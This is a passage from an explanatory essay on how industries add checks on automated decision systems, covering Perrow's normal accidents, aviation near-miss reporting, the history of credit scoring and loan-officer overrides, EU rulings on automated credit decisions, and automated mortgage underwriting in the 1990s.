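A third reading of the history is that industries extend a machine's authority until something goes badly wrong, and only then build the checks that might have prevented it. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers the year after the 1987 crash, and Boeing limited MCAS only after two airliners had crashed. If this reading is right, there were few checks before the failures, rather than checks that had worn away. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why capable people waited, especially where they had some warning.

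One explanation is that organisations misread the warnings. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on safety investigations in health care, describes Turner's theory that man-made disasters develop over an incubation period, during which the organisation believes it is operating safely and misses or ignores the early signs of trouble. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that in some systems nobody could have foreseen the failure.

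### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that adding warnings and safeguards, engineers' usual response to danger, fails in some systems because their complexity makes accidents inevitable. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

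Systems are prone to such accidents when they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means each part depends closely on the others, with little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives examples. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can see what is happening in a failure but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, so a few small faults can combine and spread before anyone works out what is wrong.

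At Three Mile Island, four faults occurred together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted. Perrow thought all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

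### How a safety device can add a way to fail

A safety device is one more part that can break or affect other parts. A system of ten parts has 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh part adds ten more pairs and 45 new groups of three. Most of the pairs will never matter, but the designers can't know which ones do until they have checked them.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also lead people to take more risks. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because they trusted a second seal to hold if the main one failed, but when the main seal failed, it caused the second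 to fail too.

Two safeguards can cause trouble together even when each works properly. Suppose a lender's program suspends automatic loans when more than 3% of repayments are late. The lender later adds a fraud filter that holds unusual repayments for two days. After a public holiday, the filter holds thousands of genuine repayments, the program counts them as late, and automatic lending stops.

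Something similar happened on a larger scale in the flash crash of 2010. Min and Borch (2022) report in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that many trading programs paused automatically when their market data looked unreliable, which made the fall worse. But prices recovered after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted all trading for five seconds, so an automatic halt can help or do harm depending on who stops and who keeps trading.

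Perrow's theory is hard to test, because a plant that runs safely for forty years doesn't refute a prediction of rare accidents. He cites one study that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory. He also thought most accidents had more ordinary causes. He attributed Challenger, Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes, and blamed the 2008 financial crisis on human actions such as financiers' wrongdoing. His explanations for avoidable accidents include pressure to produce and firms' ability to leave the public with the losses. The theory of normal accidents therefore explains why some checks have to come late, but most come late because waiting was cheaper for the people in charge.

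Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups. Engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or replace a dangerous material. Some protections don't depend on predicting the cause of an accident. A ship's designer, for example, can provide lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink. An authority limit can work the same way. A cap on automatic loans reduces the damage from a coding error, a fraud or a recession, and a lender can set one before any of them happens.

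### Organisations that seldom fail

A rival school of researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the school began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* lists the three organisations in their early fieldwork: the FAA's air traffic control system, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear plant.

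These organisations put safety first, train constantly and study small errors before they grow. They also spread authority widely. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can abort a landing but can't order one, so a mistaken abort usually causes only a delay. Because trial and error is too dangerous, staff also learn from simulations, stories and imagined failures. If other organisations can copy these habits, an industry can build good checks without waiting for a disaster.

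The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Sagan, high-reliability theorists believe that good organisation can "compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019), and don't assume that people are perfectly rational. He found their theory less convincing than Perrow's. Groups within the nuclear system protected their own interests, training was often ineffective, and the lessons people drew from accidents sometimes made things worse. This summary of Sagan's findings comes from Perrow, who had a stake in the comparison. The system also never started an accidental war, so each school can find some support in its record.

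Dulac and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the high-reliability school. They argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are safe partly because they are loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. These cases therefore fit Perrow's theory instead of refuting it. Min and Borch add that most of the organisations the school admired were public bodies with little competition. A bank that slowed its lending to study small errors could lose customers to its competitors.

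### How aviation learns from near misses

Aviation has a way to learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. AOPA, a US pilots' association, traces it to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in different parts of the industry weren't sharing information. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots would be reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA because it also punishes them, so it asked NASA to collect and analyse the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

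According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000. If she reports it to NASA, the agency returns the strip with her name on it as a receipt, keeps no copy of it and deletes other details that could identify her. According to NASA, pilots and retired controllers and mechanics handle the reports. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA without naming her.

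The pilot does not get complete immunity. The FAA can't use her report against her, but it may learn of the mistake in another way, for example from a controller. It may then record a violation, though it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

1. She broke the rule by accident.
2. The event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
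4. She can prove that she reported the event to NASA within ten days.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The scheme originally gave people who filed reports more protection, and the FAA came to believe that this prevented it from enforcing its rules. When the FAA proposed to narrow the protection, people in aviation objected at once. Under any such scheme, the regulator lets some careless people escape a penalty in return for information it would not otherwise have.

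The effect of the reports is harder to establish. The FAA promises to correct the defects they reveal, but cites no particular repair in its account of the programme. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, since it also depends on how willing people are to write them. Civil aviation's accident rate has fallen, as Perrow himself acknowledged, but airlines also improved their aircraft and training over the same decades. Airlines have also set up similar programmes, which is better evidence of an effect. American Airlines started one in 1994, in which the company, the union and the FAA review reports together. By March 2025, 262 operators had joined the national version. They may value the information, or mainly want to protect their staff from penalties.

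The system fits this view in one respect, because it took a crash to create it. But it now lets the FAA find hazards before anyone dies, which this view implies industries don't do.

### Whether finance and lending have an equivalent

Finance has no close equivalent to aviation's reporting system. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, regulators do require trading firms to test their programs continuously and submit regular assessments of their own safeguards. But these reports come from the firm instead of the individual who made a mistake, and they go to the body that can punish the firm. Aviation also has a crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress separated from the Department of Transportation in 1974, whereas the official report on the flash crash came from the two agencies that regulated the markets involved.

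Some trading firms do study their near misses. Min and Borch spent time at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people, which showed them its internal incident reports. Such access is rare in a secretive industry. A firm that finds a dangerous fault in its software has little reason to warn a rival, whereas airlines share an interest in preventing crashes that would scare passengers away from flying.

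A further problem in lending is that a near miss may look like a success. If a program approves a borrower who can't afford the loan, rising house prices may let him sell the house and repay in full. The lender then records a good decision. If the program wrongly refuses an applicant, nobody finds out that she would have repaid. Defaults are more informative, though they often come years after the decision.

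### When people learn from failure

Waiting for failures before building checks works only if the losses are survivable. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 and soon had to sell itself to a competitor, but other brokers could learn from its mistake. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* makes the same distinction for whole markets, arguing that they recovered within minutes of the flash crashes it considered, while the 2008 crisis almost brought down the global financial system. Near misses do even less damage. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly in other circumstances. A plant manager could treat such a release as a warning, but he could also wrongly take it as proof that his plant was safe.

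Someone also has to find the real cause. Perrow observed that investigators usually blame the operators first, which spares the company an expensive redesign. They may also blame faults found at a plant after an accident without checking whether other plants had the same faults and no accident. After US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters, the authorities took hundreds of corrective steps, but most had little to do with the cause, according to Perrow's summary of a study by Scott Snook.

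Knowing the cause of a failure does little good unless somebody has the power to impose a repair. An aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of one type until the maker fixes it. European trading rules from 2018 require "suitable" risk controls and "appropriate" testing but let firms decide what those words mean. Min and Borch warn that a firm could comply on paper without making the market much more stable. Insurers can sometimes impose repairs by refusing to cover dangerous plants, but they can lose interest in doing so. Perrow describes a large reinsurer that found it made more money from moving premiums between currencies than from careful underwriting. It cut its staff of inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept riskier properties.

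Finally, the repair has to stay in place after people forget the failure. Suppose a lending limit costs a bank $2 million a year in lost business and prevents a $50 million loss that would otherwise have a 5% chance of happening each year. The limit prevents an average of $2.5 million in losses a year, so it is worth keeping. But there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass in which the loss would not have happened anyway. A manager who serves for those ten years sees $20 million of lost business and no benefit, and a rival without the limit looks better run.

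### Lasting repairs and temporary ones

In the hopeful version of the third reading, each failure produces a lasting repair. The first failure harms people, but the industry doesn't repeat the mistake, and its checks improve over time. In the pessimistic version, the repair is too specific to the last failure to prevent the next one, and people relax it in calm years because it costs them business. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Dulac and colleagues quote an analysis that found budget pressure and fears for the programme's survival had "gradually eroded a number of vital procedures".

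Choosing between the two versions requires following a check added after one disaster through the next boom and the next failure. A rule that limits the total value of a broker's orders covers many kinds of faulty software, while a rule that bans the error behind the last loss covers only that error. If a check was still in force when a different fault appeared, and it reduced the damage, that supports the hopeful version.

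The pessimistic version resembles the view that checks wear away unnoticed, but it should be easier to test. When a regulator grants an exemption or a bank raises a limit, it usually records the decision, so a historian can find the change in the rule book.

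## Credit scores and the decline of the loan officer's judgment

Credit scoring is a simple case for testing whether checks weaken unnoticed, because the first scores were only advice. By the end of the twentieth century, large US lenders were approving and refusing many consumer loans by score. Either someone decided to give scores that authority, or loan officers got so used to following them that scores came to determine the outcome without anyone deciding they should.

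### From the interview to the printed card

Before credit scoring, lenders judged borrowers largely by talking to them and asking others about them. Josh Lauer's *Creditworthy* (2017) describes credit managers who used the interview to assess an applicant's character as well as income. Two officers could reach different decisions on the same facts, and they left much of what they relied on out of the file.

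In 1941 the economist David Durand published a statistical study of which borrowers repaid instalment loans. Academic writers usually call it the first use of statistics to select borrowers, but Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, finds it unclear whether Durand influenced any working system. Some lenders were developing their own scoring systems. In the 1950s, teams of women at the Chicago mail-order company Spiegel's ran one with punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

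Fair, Isaac, the company William Fair and Earl Isaac founded in 1956, spread scoring across the industry. When it wrote to fifty large lenders about the idea, only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. Fair, Isaac installed its first scorecards there in 1958, and by 1960 it had built a system for the lender's 800 offices. The scorecard was a physical card that clerks had to use without a calculator, so they only looked up numbers and added them.

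Making a scorecard took far more work than using one. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) describes how Fair, Isaac's staff photographed old loan files in branch offices, and how housewives near its California headquarters were paid about seven cents a file to turn the handwriting into codes. Analysts then looked for facts on the application that separated borrowers who had repaid from those who hadn't. Each lender had its own definition of a bad loan, which might be one missed payment or three months without any. A card cost about $32,000 to develop and suited only the lender whose files were used to make it.

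### A small scorecard

Suppose a finance company scores applicants on five facts. Scientific Marketer (2007), a practitioner's blog, lists time in a job and time at an address among the facts commonly used, because they indicate stability. The points in this example are invented.

| Question | Applicant's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 3 years | 42 |
| Time in job | 6 years | 58 |
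| Housing | Rents | 35 |
| Bank accounts | One current account | 38 |
| Earlier loans from this lender | One, repaid | 40 |
| **Total** | | **213** |

To interpret the total, the lender needs to know how borrowers with similar scores repaid. Poon describes a scale from the 1970s on which there were ten good loans for every bad one at 200 to 219 points, and every further 20 points doubled the odds. The odds at the bottom of each band are therefore 10 × 2^((score − 200)/20). The last column below uses an assumed profit to the lender of $300 on a good loan and an assumed loss of $2,400 on a bad one.

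| Score | Good loans per bad loan | Chance of default | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180–199 | 5 | 16.7% | –$150 |
| 200–219 | 10 | 9.1% | $55 |
| 220–239 | 20 | 4.8% | $171 |
| 240–259 | 40 | 2.4% | $234 |
| 260–279 | 80 | 1.2% | $267 |
| 280 or more | 160 | 0.6% | $283 |

Twenty extra points on any question double the odds, so by adding points a clerk was in effect multiplying odds.

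Managers, rather than the card, determine who gets a loan by setting a cut-off, the lowest score they will accept. With these figures they would choose 200, and the applicant with 213 points would get her loan. If the lender raised its interest rate until a good loan earned $500, the 180–199 band would make about $17 a loan, and managers might lower the cut-off to 180. Fair, Isaac suggested that lenders set the first cut-off either to make as many loans as before with fewer defaults or to make more loans at the old default rate.

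The early shift to credit scoring looks more like a deliberate choice than gradual drift. Managers chose the cut-off score and told the branches to use it, partly because they wanted hundreds of offices to apply one policy. Loan officers lost authority to head office as much as to the scorecard.

### Overrides and their limits

Most lenders still let officers depart from the score in some cases. Suppose another applicant gives the same answers but has been in her job for only three months, which earns 30 points instead of 58. Her total is 185, which is below the cut-off. The officer learns that she left a steady job for a better-paid one and approves the loan anyway. Lenders call this a low-side override. In a high-side override, the officer refuses an applicant who scored above the cut-off, perhaps because her employer has just announced that it is closing.

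Lenders can control overrides by requiring officers to record a reason for each one and by setting a maximum. If 400 applicants score below the cut-off in a month and managers cap approvals of these applicants, known as low-side overrides, at 5% of the group, officers must refuse at least 380, whatever they think of them. If officers rarely override the score under such a cap, that isn't evidence that they have stopped paying attention, because their managers have openly taken most of the decision away from them.

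Lenders had good reasons for such caps. An officer may approve a weak applicant because she knows something useful, or she may do it because she likes him or has a sales target to meet. Overrides can also bring back discrimination if officers make exceptions more readily for white applicants than for Black applicants with the same scores.

A lender can test its officers' exceptions by tracking the loans approved that way. If loans approved at 180 to 199 points default one time in six, as the card predicts, the officers' extra knowledge isn't helping. If only one in 20 defaults, the officers know something the card leaves out. High-side overrides are rejections, so they leave no loans to track. This makes it much easier for a lender to learn that its officers are too generous than that they are too strict.

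### How anti-discrimination law favoured scoring

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Poon notes that the National Commission on Consumer Finance had already endorsed credit scoring in 1972, and that Congress was worried about arbitrary decisions by lenders. A lender accused of bias could point to a scorecard that gave every applicant the same points for the same answers, but it was harder to show that a loan officer's impressions were consistent.

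Regulation B, the rule that puts the Act into effect, gave scoring a legal category of its own. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system has to meet four conditions:

1. It rests on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
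3. Its makers developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

The regulation classes any method other than a sound scoring system as a "judgmental system", including an officer's opinion. The difference matters most for age. A lender may use age as a predictor in a sound scoring system if the system doesn't count being 62 or older against anyone. An officer using judgment may not use age as a predictor, and may consider it only where it bears on something else, such as whether an applicant's income will last until the loan ends.

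The conditions also act as a check on the formula because the lender has to keep testing it, but they don't guarantee fairness. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation, also endorsed an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient business reason. A scorecard built from past loans also contains no repayment record for people whom earlier loan officers refused. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, found that widely used US scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information.

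### A score made outside the bank

The case for drift is stronger for the period after lenders began buying scores instead of scorecards. Around 1980 Fair, Isaac started to build scorecards entirely from the records of credit bureaus, companies that collect borrowers' repayment histories from many lenders. Banks used them to choose whom to send credit card offers. Their earlier screening rules had eliminated anyone who failed a single test, but the scores let them accept a weakness in one part of a file if the rest was strong. The people being screened hadn't applied for anything, so no loan officer interviewed them or had an application to judge.

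The general-purpose FICO score went on sale in 1989 and, according to Poon, was available at all three national bureaus from 1991. Fair, Isaac scaled it so that a given number meant the same risk whichever bureau supplied it. When one bureau, TRW, tried to back out of its contract talks, large lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere, and TRW returned to the talks. A small bank with too few past loans to build its own scorecard could now buy a score for each applicant.

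Lenders soon used the same score to set credit limits and interest rates and to decide which late payers to chase. From 1995 they used it in mortgage lending too. Each lender made this choice for itself, but nobody decided how much authority one company's score should have over a person's access to credit as a whole. An applicant refused by one bank could find that the next used the same score. Lenders also relied on it partly out of habit. A CitiBank analyst told Poon that the score had changed little because "bankers hate change", and that a bank as large as his could probably build its own.

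### Scores against human judgment

Whether officers should have resisted depends partly on whether their judgment was better than the score. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) examines a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Until June 2001, staff at each dealership questioned applicants without seeing their bureau records, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 down. Headquarters then required all dealerships to use a score. Minimum down payments rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants, and safer applicants could borrow more for a better car.

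Einav and colleagues compared loans from 2000 with loans made in the year after the change. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. Fewer of the riskiest applicants bought a car, and the buyers among them defaulted less often. Profit on safer applicants rose mostly because their loans were larger. Of the borrowers in the safest third by score, 50.3% repaid in full, compared with 30.5% in the riskiest third. Because the study compares two periods, the slowing economy could have affected the results, though adjusting for local conditions made little difference.

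The 2009 draft found little evidence that scoring brought the dealerships' profits closer together, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), reported that it had. The later finding fits the idea that the score replaced local judgment of uneven quality. In this company, too, headquarters ordered the shift in authority, and it took effect on a known date.

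*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) gives firmer evidence from a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest US car lenders. In 2013 the lender introduced a system that could decide applications by itself. It randomly assigned each of about two million applications to the system or a human underwriter, and made about 140,000 loans. Human-underwritten loans earned a profit of 26.4%, while the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more and were 1.6 points less likely to default. Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers about 0.44 points more interest, so a more profitable decision wasn't always better for the customer.

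Some of the gap came from incentives. The lender restricted risky loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters were competing with other lenders for the dealers' business. They tended to offer risky borrowers loans just under that limit at attractive rates. Among loans near the limit, the machine's default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower. The published version, *Rise of the Machines* (2025), reports that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans but that the underwriters did worse on complex, risky ones. This counts against the usual defence of discretion, that people should handle the hard cases.

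Neither study tested whether officers can improve on a score they have already seen. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) did so in *Machine + Man*, with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of the companies received computer-generated scores and recommended credit limits, but a random half also got a slider for adjusting the limits and were told to use their expertise and private information. The companies with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other companies' customers.

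Credit risk improved only among very obscure private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more orders, which may have been a deliberate trade. The customers were businesses, so the result may not apply to a person who wants a car loan. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern in small-business lending, where officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when the decision relied more on information that doesn't fit in a database.

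How a lender asks for judgment also seems to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's advice. Officers can sometimes be a useful check, but a lender has to give them a reason to examine the advice and a way to act on what they find.

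### Reasons for a refusal

The adverse-action notice is the oldest legal response to the growing authority of credit scores. A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant, normally within 30 days, and give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

The regulation's official commentary suggests finding the reasons by comparing her points on each question with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. If they averaged 55 points for time in job and she got 30, and she came closer to the average on everything else, the main reason is her length of employment. She can then correct a mistake or apply again later, but the notice doesn't require anyone to reconsider the refusal.

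US policy has recently moved away from testing scores by their effects. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over Regulation B in 2011, proposed removing the effects test from it. The proposal did not change lenders' duty to give reasons, which Congress had written into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself.

### When the score is the decision

European law deals more directly with automated advice that becomes a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. A lender could seem to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each refusal, and a credit bureau could say that it only supplies a score.

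In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice rejected a credit bureau's argument that it only produces scores and leaves the decisions to lenders. A bank had refused a woman a loan based on information that included her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her a general outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants would lack legal protection, because the bureau would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked.

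This test depends on what lenders do with a score, regardless of who has the formal right to ignore it. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers, the bureau can't defend itself by pointing to the bank's power to approve them. It needs one of the grounds that Article 22 allows, such as the applicant's explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. But the ruling leaves national courts to decide how heavily lenders must rely on the score for the test to be met. A high refusal rate could also come from officers who examined every file and agreed with the score.

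An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

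The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is refused credit. It classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their makers must document and test them and ensure that a person can oversee and override them. The Act also requires measures to make overseers aware of automation bias. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

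A separate consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers whose assessment involved automated processing the right to an explanation and to a review by a person. The reviewer can improve on the score only with information the score left out. An applicant with a new, better-paid job can supply that information, but an applicant whose file contains little may have little to add.

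## Automated mortgage underwriting and the credit boom of the 2000s

Mortgage lenders adopted credit scores later than card companies did. A house secures a mortgage, and many lenders doubted that a score designed to predict missed card payments would be much use in predicting defaults on home loans. Until the early 1990s, their underwriters, the staff who judge applications, mostly worked by hand from written guidelines. The most influential guidelines came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and so provide the money for new ones.

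In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both released automated underwriting systems. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first applied the company's existing guidelines, while Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector applied new rules based on statistics about past defaults. Comparing the two systems helps show whether automating a lending rule changes it, and who notices if it does.

### The debt limit

The rule that changed most was the limit on the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's gross monthly income that goes on debt payments. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that manual guidelines typically kept this ratio below 36%, though underwriters had some discretion. In 1996 a journalist described cases in which Loan Prospector had accepted ratios as high as 72%.

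Suppose a household earns $5,000 a month and pays $400 of it on a car loan. The table shows the largest 30-year mortgage the household could get at 8% interest under each of three limits, leaving out property tax and insurance.

| Debt-to-income limit | Total debt payments allowed | Left for the mortgage | Largest mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | $1,800 | $1,400 | $191,000 |
| 50% | $2,500 | $2,100 | $286,000 |
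| 72% | $3,600 | $3,200 | $436,000 |

Few borrowers came near 72%. In its early years, Loan Prospector generally accepted high ratios only when something offset them, such as a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings. But by 1999, both companies seem to have allowed high ratios in a much wider range of cases.

Freddie Mac had a statistical reason for relaxing the limit on debt ratios. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, explain that a borrower's initial debt ratio adds little to a forecast of default. Many defaults happen when someone loses income while owing more than the house is worth, because an owner with enough equity could sell and repay the loan. A borrower who loses her job can't keep up the payments whether they took 30% or 45% of her salary. Down payments and credit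 scores predicted default much better. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

A one-page worksheet that Freddie Mac gave to underwriters shows how it weighed these facts. The underwriter added up "risk units", and a loan with 15 or fewer met the standard. Foote and colleagues used the worksheet to score hypothetical loans. A loan to a borrower with a 10% down payment, a credit score above 790 and a debt ratio above 50.5% got 14 units and passed. Another borrower had the same down payment and a debt ratio below 32.6%, but a credit score of 640. That loan got 17 units and failed, although the borrower would easily have met the old debt limit.

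### Whether the statistics beat the underwriters

Some lenders had tried to automate their underwriters' judgment instead. In 1993 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, introduced a program whose rules came from watching expert underwriters at work. Its developers found that underwriters had no step-by-step method for the program to copy. An underwriter also sees too few defaults in a career to learn how far a good credit record makes up for a small down payment. A program that copied underwriters would be fast and consistent, but it would repeat their mistakes.

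Freddie Mac compared its worksheet with human judgment on about 1,000 loans it had bought and its quality-control staff had then found to be outside its guidelines. Scoring 700 of them on the worksheet took a few hours, and about half passed. Underwriters spent six months reviewing all 1,000 and also passed about half, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, the loans that failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those that passed. The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved.

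Freddie Mac was testing its own method, on an unusual set of loans from a single lender. But the result agrees with the evidence from car lending that underwriters did worst on complex, risky applications. It also makes it hard to argue that manual review was a strong check that the software removed.

### Accept or caution

A loan officer using Loan Prospector entered details of the borrower and the loan, and for most applications the program returned either "accept" or "caution". After an "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the mortgage without further analysis. After a "caution", an underwriter had to review the application by hand and could still find it eligible. The program could therefore commit Freddie Mac to buying a loan but could not rule one out. Its result was formally only advice to the lender, but lenders had little reason to refuse a loan with a guaranteed buyer.

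Human reviewers checked fewer loans as Freddie Mac widened the "accept" category. Foote and colleagues report results from two versions of the program on the same set of test loans. The 1995 version accepted 44.8% of them, and the accepted loans fell 90 days behind at about a fifth of the rate for the whole set. The 2000 version accepted more than 87%, and those loans fell 90 days behind at 0.7 times the rate for the whole set.

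The overall figure still looks good, but the added loans were riskier than it suggests. Assuming the 2000 version accepted everything the 1995 version had, borrowers with newly accepted loans fell behind at about 1.2 times the average rate. The program was still sorting loans well, since the loans it continued to flag did much worse than the newly accepted ones. But Freddie Mac's managers had chosen to take more risk as they gained confidence in the model, much as a lender's managers choose a cut-off score.

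Lenders in the 1994 pilot told a trade magazine about the looser debt limit, and two Freddie Mac authors advertised it in 1996 with the story of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year. After three days, she got a mortgage that would take nearly 45% of her income. Freddie Mac's manual guidelines were public, but Loan Prospector's formula was secret, so outsiders could no longer look up the rule and lenders could use the system without knowing how it worked. After complaints from borrowers and lenders, both companies published limited information in 2000. Freddie Mac listed 14 factors, and the debt ratio was not among the three most important.

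The systems also spread beyond the loans they were built for. Some lenders ran every application through one of them, including applications for loans they meant to keep. Adoption was slow at first, partly because an approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995. In the first half of 1997, lenders processed less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. Then a refinancing boom in 1998 brought in more applications than underwriters could easily handle, and by 2001 the share had risen to about 60%.

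### The case that expectations drove the boom

US house prices rose rapidly until about 2006 and then collapsed. Economists disagree about whether looser lending caused the rise or whether lenders and borrowers took more risk because they expected prices to keep rising.

Foote and colleagues looked for the answer in the relationship between income and mortgage size. For each year they estimated an equation of the form

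log(mortgage) = α + β × log(income)

where β measures how strongly mortgage size rises with income. If β is 0.6, a household with twice the income of another borrows about 52% more. If β falls to 0.4, it borrows only 32% more. Looser income limits should lower β, since they let people with low incomes borrow amounts that lenders previously refused them.

They found that β fell during the 1990s, as the new systems spread, and then stayed roughly stable through the boom. Mortgages grew by similar proportions at all income levels in the 2000s, which they take as a sign that everyone expected higher house prices. They think the looser limits of the 1990s mainly helped young graduates, who had low incomes but could expect raises, buy homes sooner. They also think government policy to expand home ownership may explain some of the change, but β remained low after that policy had shifted.

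Lenders' records overstated incomes by around 15–20% in 2005 and 2006, so the researchers used neighbourhood incomes to adjust for this and checked the results against a separate household survey. A more serious problem is that β falls only if looser rules help poorer borrowers most. If a new rule lets everyone borrow 10% more, the average mortgage rises but β stays the same. A stable β is therefore consistent with either general optimism or a general loosening of credit.

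### The case that the new rules raised prices

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared lenders that were already using one of the two systems when the systems went on public sale in 1995. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, lists nine such users of Loan Prospector and 18 of Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at about the same time, but only the Loan Prospector group got new rules. A lender's choice of system depended largely on which company it already sold loans to, so lenders probably didn't choose Loan Prospector in order to lend more freely.

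They measured how each group's lending changed after 1994 and subtracted one change from the other to remove the effect of automation itself. At the Loan Prospector lenders, the share of home loans worth more than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points more than in the other group, a relative increase of about 10% from an average of 22%. The increase was no larger among low-income borrowers. They found almost no effect on loans that also had to meet other rules, such as those sold to Fannie Mae, which supports their view that Loan Prospector's rules were the cause.

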